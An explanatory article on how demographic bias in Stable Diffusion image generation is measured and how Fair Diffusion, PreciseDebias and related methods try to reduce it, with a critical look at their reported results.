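# Debiasing Stable Diffusion: how Fair Diffusion, PreciseDebias and fairness finetuning work, and how much they reduce measured bias

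## Demographic skew in Stable Diffusion and how it is measured

Stable Diffusion is a family of open text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions called prompts. Version 1.5 (SD 1.5), released in 2022, is the version on which researchers have tested debiasing methods side by side. When a prompt names an occupation or a trait but gives no sex, race or age, the model fills in those details unevenly. For example, a batch of pictures for "firefighter" can consist entirely of white men. Debiasing methods try to change that mix after training. The main ones are Fair Diffusion, which steers each image during generation, PreciseDebias, which rewrites the prompt, and fairness finetuning, which retrains a small part of the model. Evaluating them requires measuring skew, and the result depends on who labels the faces and what mix of people counts as right.

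### How the model makes an image

In training, a program corrupts pictures with random noise and the model learns to undo the damage. The noise goes in gradually, typically over 1,000 steps, until nothing else remains. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, write the noisy picture at step t as

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

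where x₀ is the original picture, ε is Gaussian noise, and ᾱₜ shrinks towards 0 as t grows. A neural network called the U-Net takes xₜ as input and learns to predict ε.

Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. The U-Net estimates the noise, the program subtracts a little of it, and the cycle repeats, usually 20 to 30 times with current sampling methods. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, the latent (written z), and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt produces a different person on each run. Each prompt therefore has a distribution of people, and skew is a property of that distribution. Researchers can also reuse the same starting noise to generate an image with and without a debiasing method and compare the two.

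The prompt enters through the text encoder, which comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It converts the prompt into vectors, and the U-Net receives those vectors at every step. A technique called classifier-free guidance then strengthens their effect. The U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, the paper on Fair Diffusion, give the formula as

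ε̃ = ε(zₜ) + s · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ)]

Here c is the encoded prompt and s is the guidance scale. At s = 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt. At s = 7.5, a common setting, the difference the prompt makes is multiplied by 7.5. If the prediction for some value is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. (Some papers write the scale as 1 + w, which gives the same formula.) The bracket contains everything the prompt changes about the prediction, so if the word "nurse" shifts the image towards a woman's face as well as a uniform, the scale multiplies both shifts.

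A debiasing method can intervene at four points in this chain. It can change the prompt before it reaches the text encoder, as PreciseDebias does. It can change the text encoder or its output vectors. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) tried their method on several components and recommend starting with the ones that process language. A method can also change the U-Net, by retraining its weights or editing its activations as it runs. Finally, it can leave every component unchanged and add a term to the noise prediction, as Fair Diffusion does. Cleaning the training data would intervene even earlier, but Friedrich and colleagues cite an attempt with another diffusion model, GLIDE, which remained biased after filtering and generalised less well.

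### Implicit and explicit bias

*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 47,040 prompts, distinguishes two kinds of bias. Implicit bias is skew when the prompt leaves the protected attribute (sex, race or age) open, as when "a nurse" yields only women. Explicit bias is a systematic failure, rather than a random slip, in following a prompt that does state the attribute, as when "a male nurse" still yields women. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of explicit bias in Qwen-Image, a newer model, which drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation" and still drew a man in every sampled image when the prompt asked for a woman mover.

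Debiasing methods mostly target implicit bias, which can only be measured across a batch of images and against some standard for what the batch should look like. No single picture of "a nurse" is wrong, because the prompt doesn't specify a gender. If the prompt is "a male nurse", one can check each picture on its own.

### From training data to output

Friedrich and colleagues traced implicit bias in SD 1.5 to its training data, LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images scraped from the web. They used CLIP to search the English-language part of LAION-5B for "A photo of the face of a" followed by each of some 150 occupations, which returned 1.83 million images. They then generated 250 images per occupation with the same wording and ran the same gender classifier on both sets. Their ideal was an even gender split, give or take four percentage points.

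The model amplified the bias for 56% of occupations, generating images that were further from balance than the training images. For 22%, the two shares were within four percentage points of each other, and for the remaining 22%, the generated images were closer to balance. Among these, images for "designer" were still outside the balanced band, and images for "aide" were skewed in the opposite direction from the training data. Images for "teacher" were close to even in LAION-5B but skewed in the output.

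Of the 150 occupations, 86 leaned male and 64 leaned female. These leanings cancel when averaged, and the mean falls inside the fair band. A single overall percentage would have made SD 1.5 look fair, so a serious measure has to calculate the skew for each prompt before averaging.

The 56% is a rough figure. With 250 images, a share near one half has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way. This is wider than the four-point margin that separates "amplified" from "reflected", so chance will have put some occupations in the wrong category. The search used to find the training images was also skewed. When the team tested CLIP itself, it encoded men's faces closer to pictures of science and engineering, and women's faces closer to pictures of arts and caregiving. Friedrich and colleagues do not estimate how much the data, CLIP and the training procedure each contribute to the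 bias, and their audit cannot separate these effects.

### Newer models

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion still skew towards men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested 20 occupations on four generations of the model, with five wordings of each prompt and 100 images per occupation and model. Men made up 77.0% of the images from SD 1.5, 77.3% from SD 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from SD 3 Medium. Even for the half of the occupations that are historically female, 57.6% of the images across all four models showed men. The oddest result was for social workers, who are 82% women in US labour statistics but 22% women in SD 1.5's images, so the model is not exaggerating the gender imbalance of the real workforce in that case.

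Commercial systems are also skewed, though not all in the same direction. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) collected 1,600 images each from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using only phrases such as "a person, photorealistic". Google's model produced 93.7% women and OpenAI's 70.6% men. A classifier labelled about 96% of the people from both models as white. Even between similar phrases, GPT Image 1.5's results varied from 99.2% men for "a human being" to 72.5% women for "someone".

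Gender skew can also vary with the number of people in the image. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (Entezami, Lan and Endres, 2026) used prompts taken from university course material. For individual programming, all 64 lone programmers that GPT Image 2 generated were men. Its group images of project management showed 42 men and 44 women.

Small changes in wording have large effects on SD 1.5 too. In Plitsis and colleagues' tests, it generated a man every time for an engineer in glasses, concentrating on a design problem with a serious expression, and a woman in 85% of images for a doctor with "compassionate eyes" and a warm smile. A bias figure for SD 1.5 therefore applies only to the set of prompts used to measure it.

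### Turning faces into proportions

Nearly all of these numbers come from classifiers, because labelling tens of thousands of images by hand is impractical. Usually, a detector finds the face in each image, and the program takes the largest if there are several. A second network assigns that face a probability for each category, and the program keeps the most likely one. It then counts the labels for each prompt and divides by the number of images. Many of the classifiers were trained on FairFace, a dataset of real faces labelled by sex, race and age.

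Automatic labels for sex are reasonably accurate. Gupta and Brown checked 50 images by eye and agreed with their classifier on 48. If that 4% error rate were the same for men and women, a true share of 77% would be measured as 75%, too small a difference to affect the conclusion. Race and age are harder to label. Luo and colleagues compared several automatic labellers with ten human annotators on 1,000 generated images. The best off-the-shelf labeller was 100% accurate on sex, 74.3% on race and 82.1% on age. After further training on 195,028 FairFace images, its accuracy rose to 98.6% on race and 95.2% on age.

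Those last figures depend on which racial categories are used. Luo and colleagues use four (White, Black, East Asian and South Asian) and leave out Hispanic, arguing that it is an ethnicity whose members look too varied to identify by sight. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, kept the category and found it hard to label consistently. They compared two human raters with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.786 between the two humans and averaged 0.715 between the humans and Gemini. For the Hispanic category alone, kappa fell to 0.463, and the humans disagreed with each other as well as with Gemini.

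Shen and colleagues found that classifiers confused some of FairFace's race categories, so they merged the categories into four: Black, Indian, Asian, and a group that combines White, Middle Eastern and Latino. Merging makes the labels more reliable but the results less informative, because a model could generate only white faces for the combined group and still score as perfectly balanced.

All the automated measurements classify sex as binary. A classifier can judge only how a face looks, not a person's identity, and researchers lack both datasets and a defensible visual test for non-binary people. Friedrich and colleagues also found that steering SD 1.5 with non-binary terms gave erratic results. The standard metrics may not match what viewers object to, either. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, collected people's ratings of bias in five image models and found that the ratings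 correlated only partially with established measures.

### Pairwise disparity

With proportions in hand, one still needs a single number per prompt. Shen and colleagues take every pair of groups, compute the absolute difference between their shares, and average over the pairs:

bias(P) = [2 / K(K − 1)] · Σ |freq(i) − freq(j)|, summed over all pairs i < j

K is the number of groups, and freq(i) is the share of images for prompt P that show group i. Perfect balance gives 0. With two groups there is only one pair, so the measure is the difference between their shares. SD 1.5 averaged .67 for gender over 50 test occupations, which corresponds to a split of about 83.5% to 16.5%.

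The disparity is an absolute value, so an occupation drawn as all women counts the same as one drawn as all men, and the result does not mean that 83.5% of the images show men. The disparity also varied widely across prompts, with a standard deviation of .29. Gupta and Brown found a disparity of similar size using different occupations, prompt wordings and a different classifier. Their Stable Diffusion 1.5 images deviated from an even split by 28.9 points on average, which is a pairwise disparity of about .58.

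The highest possible disparity falls as the number of groups grows. If every image shows the same group, only the pairs that include that group differ, and the formula gives 2/K, which is 1 for two groups, .5 for four and .25 for eight. SD 1.5's racial disparity of .42, measured across four groups, is therefore much nearer its maximum than the gender disparity of .67. A mix of 88% for one group and 4% for each of the other three would produce a racial disparity of .42.

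Even a perfectly balanced model will usually score above 0 by chance, just as 60 flips of a fair coin rarely give exactly 30 heads. The table shows the values that Shen and colleagues measured for SD 1.5 alongside the maximum score and the score that chance alone would give at their sample sizes. The chance score comes from a simple calculation that assumes error-free labels.

| Attribute | Groups | Images per prompt | Balanced model, by chance | SD 1.5 | Maximum |
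|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 60 | about .10 | .67 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 80 | about .06 | .42 | .50 |
| Gender and race combined | 8 | 160 | about .03 | .21 | .25 |

A debiased model that scores .15 on gender is therefore much closer to balance than a reader might assume from the score alone. Other researchers measure bias differently. For example, the benchmark of Luo and colleagues has an implicit bias score on which higher means less bias, so its scores cannot be compared directly with these.

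### The choice of target

Under pairwise disparity, the ideal is equal shares for every group. A model could instead match the demographics of a national or global population, or those of the people who hold the job according to labour statistics.

The choice between labour statistics and equal shares as the benchmark hardly matters for some occupations, but for others it determines whether the models appear biased. Women make up 48% of scientists in the US figures that Gupta and Brown use, but only 1% to 18% in the images from the four Stable Diffusion models, which is far too low by either benchmark. Construction workers are 4% women in the same statistics, and the models draw them as 97% to 100% men. Those images nearly match the labour statistics but are close to as far from equal shares as possible, and a debiasing method that changed them to 50/50 would miss the labour statistics by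 46 points.

Using labour statistics as the target would make the pictures resemble the world, but it would also reproduce proportions that are partly a record of exclusion. Mucher and colleagues give the example of US lawyers, of whom 5% are Black. A model that matched this figure would show almost no Black lawyers to a child who asked for pictures of lawyers. They decline to say which target is right, partly for legal reasons. The US Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and a public body that required AI companies to meet set demographic proportions might be compelling them to speak. Their audit reports the distance from census data and leaves the judgement to whoever is buying the system. Friedrich and colleagues, by contrast, allow that one might deliberately over-represent a group for a while, for instance in advertising, to draw attention to discrimination.

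Equal shares are not a neutral target for race, because each group's share depends on how many groups the researchers define. Shen and colleagues use four merged categories, so a balanced model gives Indian faces a quarter of all images and White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces a quarter combined, which does not match any real population.

When a population is used as the target, measured skew depends on which population is chosen. Of the three models Mucher and colleagues tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo deviated most from US census figures, partly because it generated so many Asian faces, but they note that its output looks more like a global distribution. Labour statistics are also hard to use as targets because job titles do not match prompts exactly. US figures have no entry for "cleaner", only for janitors (29% women) and housekeeping cleaners (89% women), so Gupta and Brown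 used a weighted average of 46%.

Luo and colleagues base their target demographic mix on global population data in general and on US labour statistics for occupations, and they call the result a practical proxy rather than a universal standard of fairness. Fair Diffusion and fairness finetuning let the user choose the target, such as 50/50 or 70/30. A benchmark has to fix one target, so a method that aims for a different mix scores lower even if it achieves that mix exactly.

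## Fair Diffusion: steering each image as it is generated

Fair Diffusion adds a term to the noise prediction that pushes the person in the image towards one sex or the other. It picks the direction at random for each image, so over many images the mix should approach the user's target. A team mostly at TU Darmstadt first described the method in Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues' *Fair Diffusion* (2023), the preprint that also contains the LAION-5B audit. They expanded the preprint for a journal as Friedrich, Brack and colleagues' *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (2024). The method and the main gender test are the same in both, but the journal version adds measurements of age and of three more image models.

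### From prompt to steered image

Suppose a user types "a photo of the face of a firefighter". A lookup table, which any user can fill in, matches the word "firefighter" and supplies two edit texts, "female person" and "male person". The program then randomly picks one text to steer the image towards and steers it away from the other. With a 50/50 target, each text is equally likely to be picked. A 70/30 target changes only those odds.

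Because each draw is independent, the target holds only on average. A user who asks for four pictures will get four people of the same sex one time in eight, even if every edit works.

Generation then runs with the original prompt, and the formula for classifier-free guidance gains a third part:

ε̄ = ε(zₜ) + s · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ)] + γ(zₜ, e)

The first two terms make up the ordinary guided prediction for the encoded prompt c. The new term, γ, is the fair guidance, and e stands for the encoded edit texts.

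To compute γ, Fair Diffusion borrows an image-editing technique called Semantic Guidance, which Manuel Brack and colleagues introduced in *SEGA* (2023). At each step the U-Net makes one extra prediction per edit text. The program subtracts the prediction made without any prompt, which isolates what that text would change:

ψᵢ = ± [ε(zₜ, eᵢ) − ε(zₜ)]

The sign is plus for the text to promote and minus for the text to suppress. ψᵢ contains one number for every value in the latent, or 16,384 numbers for a standard 512-pixel image from SD 1.5. SEGA keeps only the largest of them, ignoring sign, and discards the rest:

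γᵢ = sᵢ · ψᵢ where |ψᵢ| reaches its λ-th percentile, and 0 everywhere else

Here sᵢ is the strength of the edit and λ is the threshold. Adding up the γᵢ for all the edit texts gives γ.

The threshold confines the edit to part of the image because the largest differences tend to lie where the concept would appear. When Brack and colleagues added glasses to a portrait and plotted the latent values that passed the threshold, those values closely matched the region where the glasses appeared. They found that changing 1–5% of the values was enough for most edits, while a change of artistic style took about 10%.

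Friedrich, Brack and colleagues' *Repository to the Paper Fair Diffusion* (2023) gives settings for the firefighter example. The threshold is 0.95, so each edit text alters only 5% of the latent, or about 820 values. The edit strength is 4 and the ordinary guidance scale is 7. For example, the U-Net might predict 0.2 for one latent value without a prompt, 0.25 for "female person" and 0.17 for "male person", while ordinary guidance gives 0.9. If both differences from 0.2 pass the threshold, a push towards women adds 4 × 0.05 and 4 × 0.03, which brings the value to 1.22.

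The program leaves γ out during a warm-up period, which lasts 10 steps in the repository's example. Early steps settle the composition and later ones fill in detail, so the delay helps preserve the pose and background. A momentum term adds a running average of past edits, which strengthens edits that continue in the same direction. This average builds up during the warm-up, so it already contributes when γ is first applied.

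Starting the steering too late would leave most of the bias in place. *LightFair* (2025), which debiases SD 1.5 by retraining its text encoder, tested when to switch on the retrained encoder. Switching after the first quarter of the process worked, but switching much later left the gender skew almost unchanged because hair and facial features had already formed. Ten warm-up steps are a fifth of a 50-step run but half of a 20-step run, so copying the repository's setting to a faster sampler may make the steering much weaker.

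The method needs no training, but with two edit texts it roughly doubles the computation for each image, because the U-Net runs four times per step instead of twice.

Friedrich and colleagues used a separate edit text instead of the simpler method of writing "female" into half of the prompts, partly because a program would have to parse each prompt to place the word correctly, whereas an edit text works with any prompt. They also compared sample images made from the same starting noise. SEGA changed the person and kept the scene, while asking for "a female firefighter" altered helmets, clothes and backgrounds, and in some cases did not clearly change the person's apparent sex. Adding "if all individuals can be a firefighter irrespective of their gender" produced entirely different pictures.

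The comparison shows only a few images and gives no counts, so it is weak evidence that prompt editing fails to change the sex of the person shown. It is better evidence that SEGA preserves composition, but this matters mainly to someone who already has a picture they like. A set of firefighter images can be balanced by sex without preserving the composition of each original.

### The gender test

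For the main test, the team regenerated SD 1.5's images for the 150 occupations in their audit, 250 per occupation, from the same starting noise. This time they used fair guidance, with an equal chance of steering in each direction. The FairFace classifier labelled the 37,500 results, and the team counted a share of women between 46% and 54% as fair. To stop opposite skews from cancelling out, they took separate medians for the occupations that lean female in the training data and those that lean male.

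Both medians fell inside the band, whereas they were clearly outside it for plain SD 1.5. The six occupations that Friedrich and colleagues plot individually were also inside it.

The median gives little information about how many occupations fall inside the band, and the team doesn't report that number. They acknowledge that some occupations still varied, and suggest that this is partly because gender is not binary and can't simply be read from a face. Chance could also explain much of the variation. If the true share is exactly 50%, a sample of 250 images still falls outside the band about one time in five. A perfect version of Fair Diffusion would therefore leave roughly 30 of the 150 occupations outside the band, and readers can't distinguish those from real failures without figures for each occupation.

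The result does imply that the edits nearly always work, at least for the male-dominated occupations that reached the band. If SD 1.5 draws only men for an occupation, only the half of the edits that push towards women can change the outcome, so 92% of those must succeed for the share of women to reach 46%.

A user study by Brack and colleagues supports a figure that high. They generated 250 portraits with the prompt "an image of the face of a random person", applied ten different edits and had three people label each result. The gender edit succeeded in every image on which at least two of the three agreed. The prompt named no occupation that could work against the edit, so this was an easier case than "firefighter". The team had first tried an automatic classifier, which was over 95% accurate on real photographs but below 20% for some attributes on the generated ones. FairFace's labels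 for sex are probably much more accurate than that, but the drop is a reason to check any classifier on generated faces before trusting it.

Fair Diffusion failed most clearly on "dishwasher". The prompt "A photo of the face of a dishwasher" mostly produced the fronts of dishwashing machines, and a search of LAION-5B for the same phrase also returned mainly appliances. Fair guidance had no person to change in these images, so the fault lies more in the prompt template than in the steering.

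Counting men and women also doesn't measure how the method depicts them. Brack and colleagues warn that edits inherit Stable Diffusion's associations with gender. Steering towards "female person" may add make-up or a particular hairstyle along with a woman's face, and a set of images split evenly between men and women would still score as balanced if all the women were stereotyped.

### How much depends on the edit texts

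The result above comes from one pair of edit texts. Friedrich and colleagues tested four alternatives on the same 150 occupations. The table lists the instructions used when the draw selects a woman, and those for men mirror them.

| Towards | Away from | Both group medians inside 46–54%? |
|---|---|---|
| "female person" | "male person" | Yes |
| "female person" | (nothing) | No |
| "female person" | "male person, female person" | No |
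| "female gender" | "gender" | No |
| "female person" | "female person, male person, non-binary person" | No |

All four alternatives still reduced the skew compared with plain SD 1.5. Pushing towards a concept without pushing away from its opposite did fairly well, so most of the effect seems to come from the push towards the concept. Two of the others push towards and away from "female person" at once, and these pushes partly cancel. The word "gender" appears to have little effect on the model.

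Some of the shortfall may be measurement error, because weaker edits produced faces that FairFace misclassified more often. The team also kept the edit strength low to avoid disturbing the images, though a higher setting would enforce the change more firmly.

Friedrich and colleagues measured only one non-binary instruction, which they call fragile. It is in the last row of the table and includes "non-binary person" among the texts to steer *away* from. The result therefore does not show whether Fair Diffusion could depict non-binary people on request, and a classifier with two categories could not have scored such an attempt.

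### Age, race and other models

In the preprint, age and race appear only in sample pictures. For the journal version, the team measured age on another 37,500 images, using three groups: under 20, 20 to 39, and 40 or over. Plain SD 1.5 mostly generated people between 20 and 39. Fair Diffusion picked one group at random for each image, then steered towards that group's description and away from the other two. If it picked the oldest group, for example, it steered towards "old person" and away from "child, young person" and "middle-aged person". This brought each group's overall share to within four percentage points of one third.

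The age test shows that the mechanism can handle more than two groups, but its target of equal thirds is odd, because one in three pictures of a dentist would show a child or a teenager. Automatic age labels are also less reliable than automatic sex labels, so the measured shares are less certain than those in the gender test.

Friedrich and colleagues still report no measurements for race in the journal version. Their evidence is images of firefighters edited for several features and a row of portraits for "A photo of a woman", each steered towards one description, such as "Asian" or "Middle Eastern". The edits changed hair, lips, noses and cheeks as well as skin tone. The researchers did not use a classifier to count the results, so they do not show that Fair Diffusion can reach a racial target.

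There is some evidence that Fair Diffusion could steer sex and race together. Because each SEGA edit changes few latent values, edits seldom interfere with each other. Brack and colleagues applied four facial edits at once in two small tests, neither of which included race. All four edits succeeded in 91% of 55 images in one test and 76% of 45 images in the other.

The journal version also extends the gender test to Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFloyd IF (which generates pixels directly instead of a latent) and Paella (which has yet another architecture). Gender skew fell in all three. The extra term can be added to any model that uses classifier-free guidance, not only SD 1.5.

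### Later tests

An outside test in *LightFair* (2025) found almost no benefit. It used the occupations from Friedrich and colleagues with a slightly different prompt, generated 100 images for each occupation, and repeated the process five times. On its gender measure, where lower is fairer, SD 1.5 scored .73 and Fair Diffusion scored .79. For race, the scores were .54 and .50. The gender scores varied by about .05 between repetitions, so the increase may be noise, but the results don't show the large improvement found in the original test.

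*LightFair* suggests that Fair Diffusion over-corrects, replacing one skew with the opposite one. That is unlikely if the direction is drawn with even odds for each image, because the score should then fall well below .73 if the edits work and stay near .73 if they all fail. Over-correction is more plausible if the testers steered every image in the same direction. The firefighter example in Friedrich and colleagues' repository makes a single image with the direction fixed towards "female person", so running it unchanged for a whole batch would produce mostly women. The scores alone can't confirm that this happened. It is also unclear which version the testers ran to get Fair Diffusion's results on the benchmark by Luo and colleagues.

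*LightFair* also measured how closely the debiased images resembled the originals. Fair Diffusion scored 75.9, about the same as fairness finetuning (76.2), which doesn't use SEGA's threshold. Any method that changes the person will lower this score, so the result doesn't disprove the claim that Fair Diffusion preserves the scene, but it doesn't show an advantage over finetuning either.

Later methods also act only during generation. Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, steer generation away from the parts of the latent space that they associate with a biased concept. They tested the method on gender, ethnicity and age in images of nurses, firefighters and CEOs, and had two people inspect 1,200 images. *Debias Anything* (2026) reports an average gender discrepancy of 0.56 for SD 1.5 on four occupations and about 0.20 with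 its own guidance. On that scale an all-male or all-female batch scores 0.71, so 0.20 corresponds to a split of roughly 64% to 36%. This is a large improvement but still well outside the band that Friedrich and colleagues used.

### The lookup table

Friedrich and colleagues applied fair guidance to every occupation prompt, whether or not the occupation was skewed, so their experiments did not test the first step of the method. Their results show what happens once guidance is on, but not how often a lookup table would turn it on when needed.

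A lookup table only covers the phrases someone has listed, so an entry for "firefighter" will not match "someone carrying a hose out of a burning house". Few people would think to list "a human being", the phrase for which GPT Image 1.5 drew almost only men. Simple word matching can also apply an entry when it shouldn't. "A male firefighter" contains the listed word, so half of the draws would steer the image away from the man the user asked for.

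Friedrich and colleagues let users decide which concepts need correcting and what mix they want, a choice that otherwise rests with the few organisations that can afford to train such models. A provider can also fill in the table beforehand so that guidance switches on automatically. The team describes automatic detection of unfair prompts as a future goal, and concedes that a malicious user could set the odds to make a bias worse.

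This works well for an advertising agency that writes its own prompts and knows what it wants to show, because the agency can add any prompt missing from the table. It works poorly for a public image service, where users may never see the table and the operator can't foresee what they will type, so neither can tell which entries are missing.

An operator could instead steer every prompt that calls for a person. This would take about twice as much computation, and the operator would still need a way to recognise those prompts and skip the ones that already state a sex. *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping* (2023) replaces the table with a detector that checks whether each prompt should be debiased. Fairness finetuning needs no list at generation time. In one example from Shen and colleagues, it reduced the gender disparity for "senator", an occupation absent from the training prompts,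 from .87 to .17.

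## PreciseDebias: rewriting the prompt with a language model

PreciseDebias replaces the lookup table with a language model that finds the person in any prompt and adds a word such as "Hispanic" or "female". The image model then runs as usual on the new prompt. Over many rewrites, the added words should follow a chosen distribution. *PreciseDebias*, a 2024 conference paper by Clemmer, Ding and Feng from the University of North Texas, applied this to gender and to four ethnic categories (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic).

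### Training the rewriter

The rewriter is LLaMA-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. To train it, Clemmer and colleagues needed pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they state an ethnicity. They gave GPT-3, a larger language model, five to ten handwritten examples and asked it for more prompts about people at work, each stating the person's ethnicity. A script then deleted the ethnicity words to make a neutral version of each prompt. In one pair, "a female nurse" caring for a premature baby becomes "a female Hispanic nurse". The team finetuned LLaMA-7B on 560 such prompts with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

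The model learns where to put the word from the training pairs and relies on its general knowledge of English for sentences it hasn't seen, with no separate step to locate the person. Two simpler programs made mistakes in placing the word. One, which searches for ethnicity words, left "A construction worker stands next to a white truck" unchanged because it treated "white" as the worker's race, and every resulting image showed a white worker. The other, which used software for picking out names and roles, turned "Jim from accounting" into "Hispanic Jim from accounting". PreciseDebias varied the construction worker's ethnicity and kept the truck white. These are single examples, and Clemmer and colleagues give no error rate for any of the three approaches.

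Every training pair contains a person whose ethnicity is missing from the neutral prompt, so the rewriter was not trained on prompts it should leave unchanged, such as a description of a landscape or "a Black nurse". The paper doesn't test either kind of prompt.

### Matching the distribution

After this training, the rewriter adds ethnicities in whatever proportions it has picked up. A loop then corrects them. The rewriter produces several versions of each neutral prompt, and a program counts how many name each group. For a group c with target share G(c), the shortfall is

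Δ(c) = G(c) − A(c) / |E|

where A(c) is the number of rewrites that name the group and |E| is the total number of rewrites. If a group falls short, the rewriter trains again on the pairs that name it, with the learning rate

R(c) = r · Δ(c) / |I|

Here r is a constant and |I| is the number of neutral prompts. A larger shortfall produces a stronger correction. Groups above their target get no training of their own, because raising the others brings them down. The loop repeats until every shortfall is below a threshold.

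The target is therefore stored in the rewriter's weights. Changing it from US population shares to equal shares requires running the training loop again, whereas a user of Fair Diffusion only changes the odds of a random draw. The loop also counts words in the prompts without checking the generated images, so it can't correct for words that the image model doesn't act on.

### One prompt, 100 rewrites

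One of the paper's neutral prompts, for example, describes a nurse in a blue smock encouraging a patient. *VersusDebias* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a later competing method, lists PreciseDebias's US targets as 77% White, 12.6% Black, 6.6% Asian and 18.4% Hispanic, each split evenly between men and women. These add up to 114.6% because US statistics also count Hispanic people under a race.

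If each rewrite names one group, as in the training pairs, 100 rewrites can't meet all four targets, and at least one group must stay 3.65 points or more below its target however long the loop runs. The expected counts below scale all four targets down by the same factor. The last column gives the actual mix in Clemmer and colleagues' test of 4,487 images.

| Word added before "nurse" | US target | Expected in 100 rewrites | Usual range by chance | Share in the image test |
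|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 77.0% | 67 | 58–76 | 66.3% |
| Black | 12.6% | 11 | 5–17 | 13.3% |
| Asian | 6.6% | 6 | 2–11 | 6.2% |
| Hispanic | 18.4% | 16 | 9–23 | 14.2% |

If those images are typical of the finished rewriter, it came within about two points of every scaled target. The share of white people is 11 points below the unscaled US figure, mostly because of the scaling. For gender, about 50 of the 100 rewrites would include "male" and 50 "female". In the paper's gender test, the split was 1,404 to 1,462.

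### The image tests

Clemmer and colleagues ran the rewritten prompts through Stable Diffusion but don't say which version. They generated 45 images for each neutral prompt, labelled them by hand and compared each group's share with its target. The gaps narrowed as training went on, and they chose ten rounds of the loop because that worked best for most groups. They plot the gaps as curves but give no before-and-after figure for Stable Diffusion on the same prompts, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

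PreciseDebias reports that the image matched the added word 97.6% of the time for ethnicity and more than 99% of the time for gender. The rate was 98% or higher for White, Black and Asian, but about 92% for Hispanic. At that rate, one of the 16 Hispanic prompts in the nurse example would probably produce someone the annotators would not label Hispanic. Human raters in Mucher and colleagues' audit also agreed least on the Hispanic category, so some of these misses may be disagreements over labels.

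### Rewriting compared with steering

PreciseDebias rewrites the prompt without access to the image model's internals, so it could in principle work with any model that accepts text, including Midjourney and DALL-E. Fair Diffusion can't be used with commercial services because it has to add a term to the noise prediction. PreciseDebias also handles prompts that nobody thought to list in advance. However, it requires a second large model, which needs about 20 GB of graphics memory according to Luo and colleagues.

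The firefighter comparison showed that adding a word to the prompt can change the clothes and background as well as the person. A more serious weakness is that rewriting depends on how closely the image model follows the prompt.

Adding a word to a prompt can also change attributes the word doesn't mention. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on SDXL Turbo, a faster variant of Stable Diffusion XL, in *BIGbench*, the first version of the benchmark later used to compare the three main debiasing methods. Women made up 51% of the images for "tennis player". When a race was added to the prompt, they made up 56% of the images for White players, 40% for Black, 35% for East Asian and 22% for South Asian. A rewriter that balanced race alone could therefore make the gender skew worse. Adding a sex to every prompt as well would fix that but leave the same problem with age, which PreciseDebias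 doesn't adjust.

### The same proportions for every occupation

The VersusDebias paper makes the main criticism of PreciseDebias, which is that it applies one set of US proportions to every prompt. Far more nurses are women than men, so drawing half of them as men makes the images less like the real workforce. US proportions also make little sense for users in other countries, who would see an Asian person in about one image in 16.

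The point about nurses holds only if the target is the actual workforce rather than equal shares. The race criticism is harder to answer, because the US racial mix is neither equal nor global. A user could train the rewriter towards other shares, but it would apply the same shares to every occupation, since the loop has a single target for all prompts.

That loop also adds up the counts over all prompts before comparing them with the target, so a rewriter that always wrote "male firefighter" and "female nurse" could pass the gender check while reproducing the stereotypes it was meant to remove.

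*KG-FairDiff* (2026), a paper on another prompt-rewriting method, retested PreciseDebias and found a similar pattern. The test used 100 prompts covering 50 occupations, with ten images each, and measured the deviation from equal shares. Over the whole set of images, PreciseDebias reduced the deviation by 0.10 for race and 0.03 for gender. Within individual prompts, however, the gender deviation rose by 0.24, which with two groups means the average prompt moved 24 percentage points further from an even split. Age didn't improve on either measure.

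The rewriter may have matched genders to occupations. The testers may also have rewritten each prompt once and used the result for all ten images, which would produce ten men or ten women for each prompt even if the rewriter was fair. The paper doesn't report how many rewrites they generated. In either case, anyone using PreciseDebias should generate a new rewrite for every image and check the balance within each prompt.

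### VersusDebias: learning which words work

Luo and colleagues' BiasIG paper calls existing debiasing methods "open-loop interventions" because they add attributes without checking the resulting images. VersusDebias does check the images it generates. Five of its six authors also worked on BIGbench, and the two projects share a labelling model and most of their targets.

Before anyone uses the system, it generates images for 103 occupations with 20 prompts each. A vision-language model labels the sex, race and age of the main person in each image. The system compares each group's share with global figures for race and with US labour statistics for the sex and age mix of each occupation. If a group is below its target, the system adds a word for that group to the occupation's list, and uses the list in the next round. If the image model draws too few elderly programmers, for example, the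 system adds "elderly" to the list for programmers, and adds it again if the next round still shows too few. A word that often fails to change the image can thus appear several times, which makes it more likely to be selected. After several rounds, the system keeps the list that came closest to the target.

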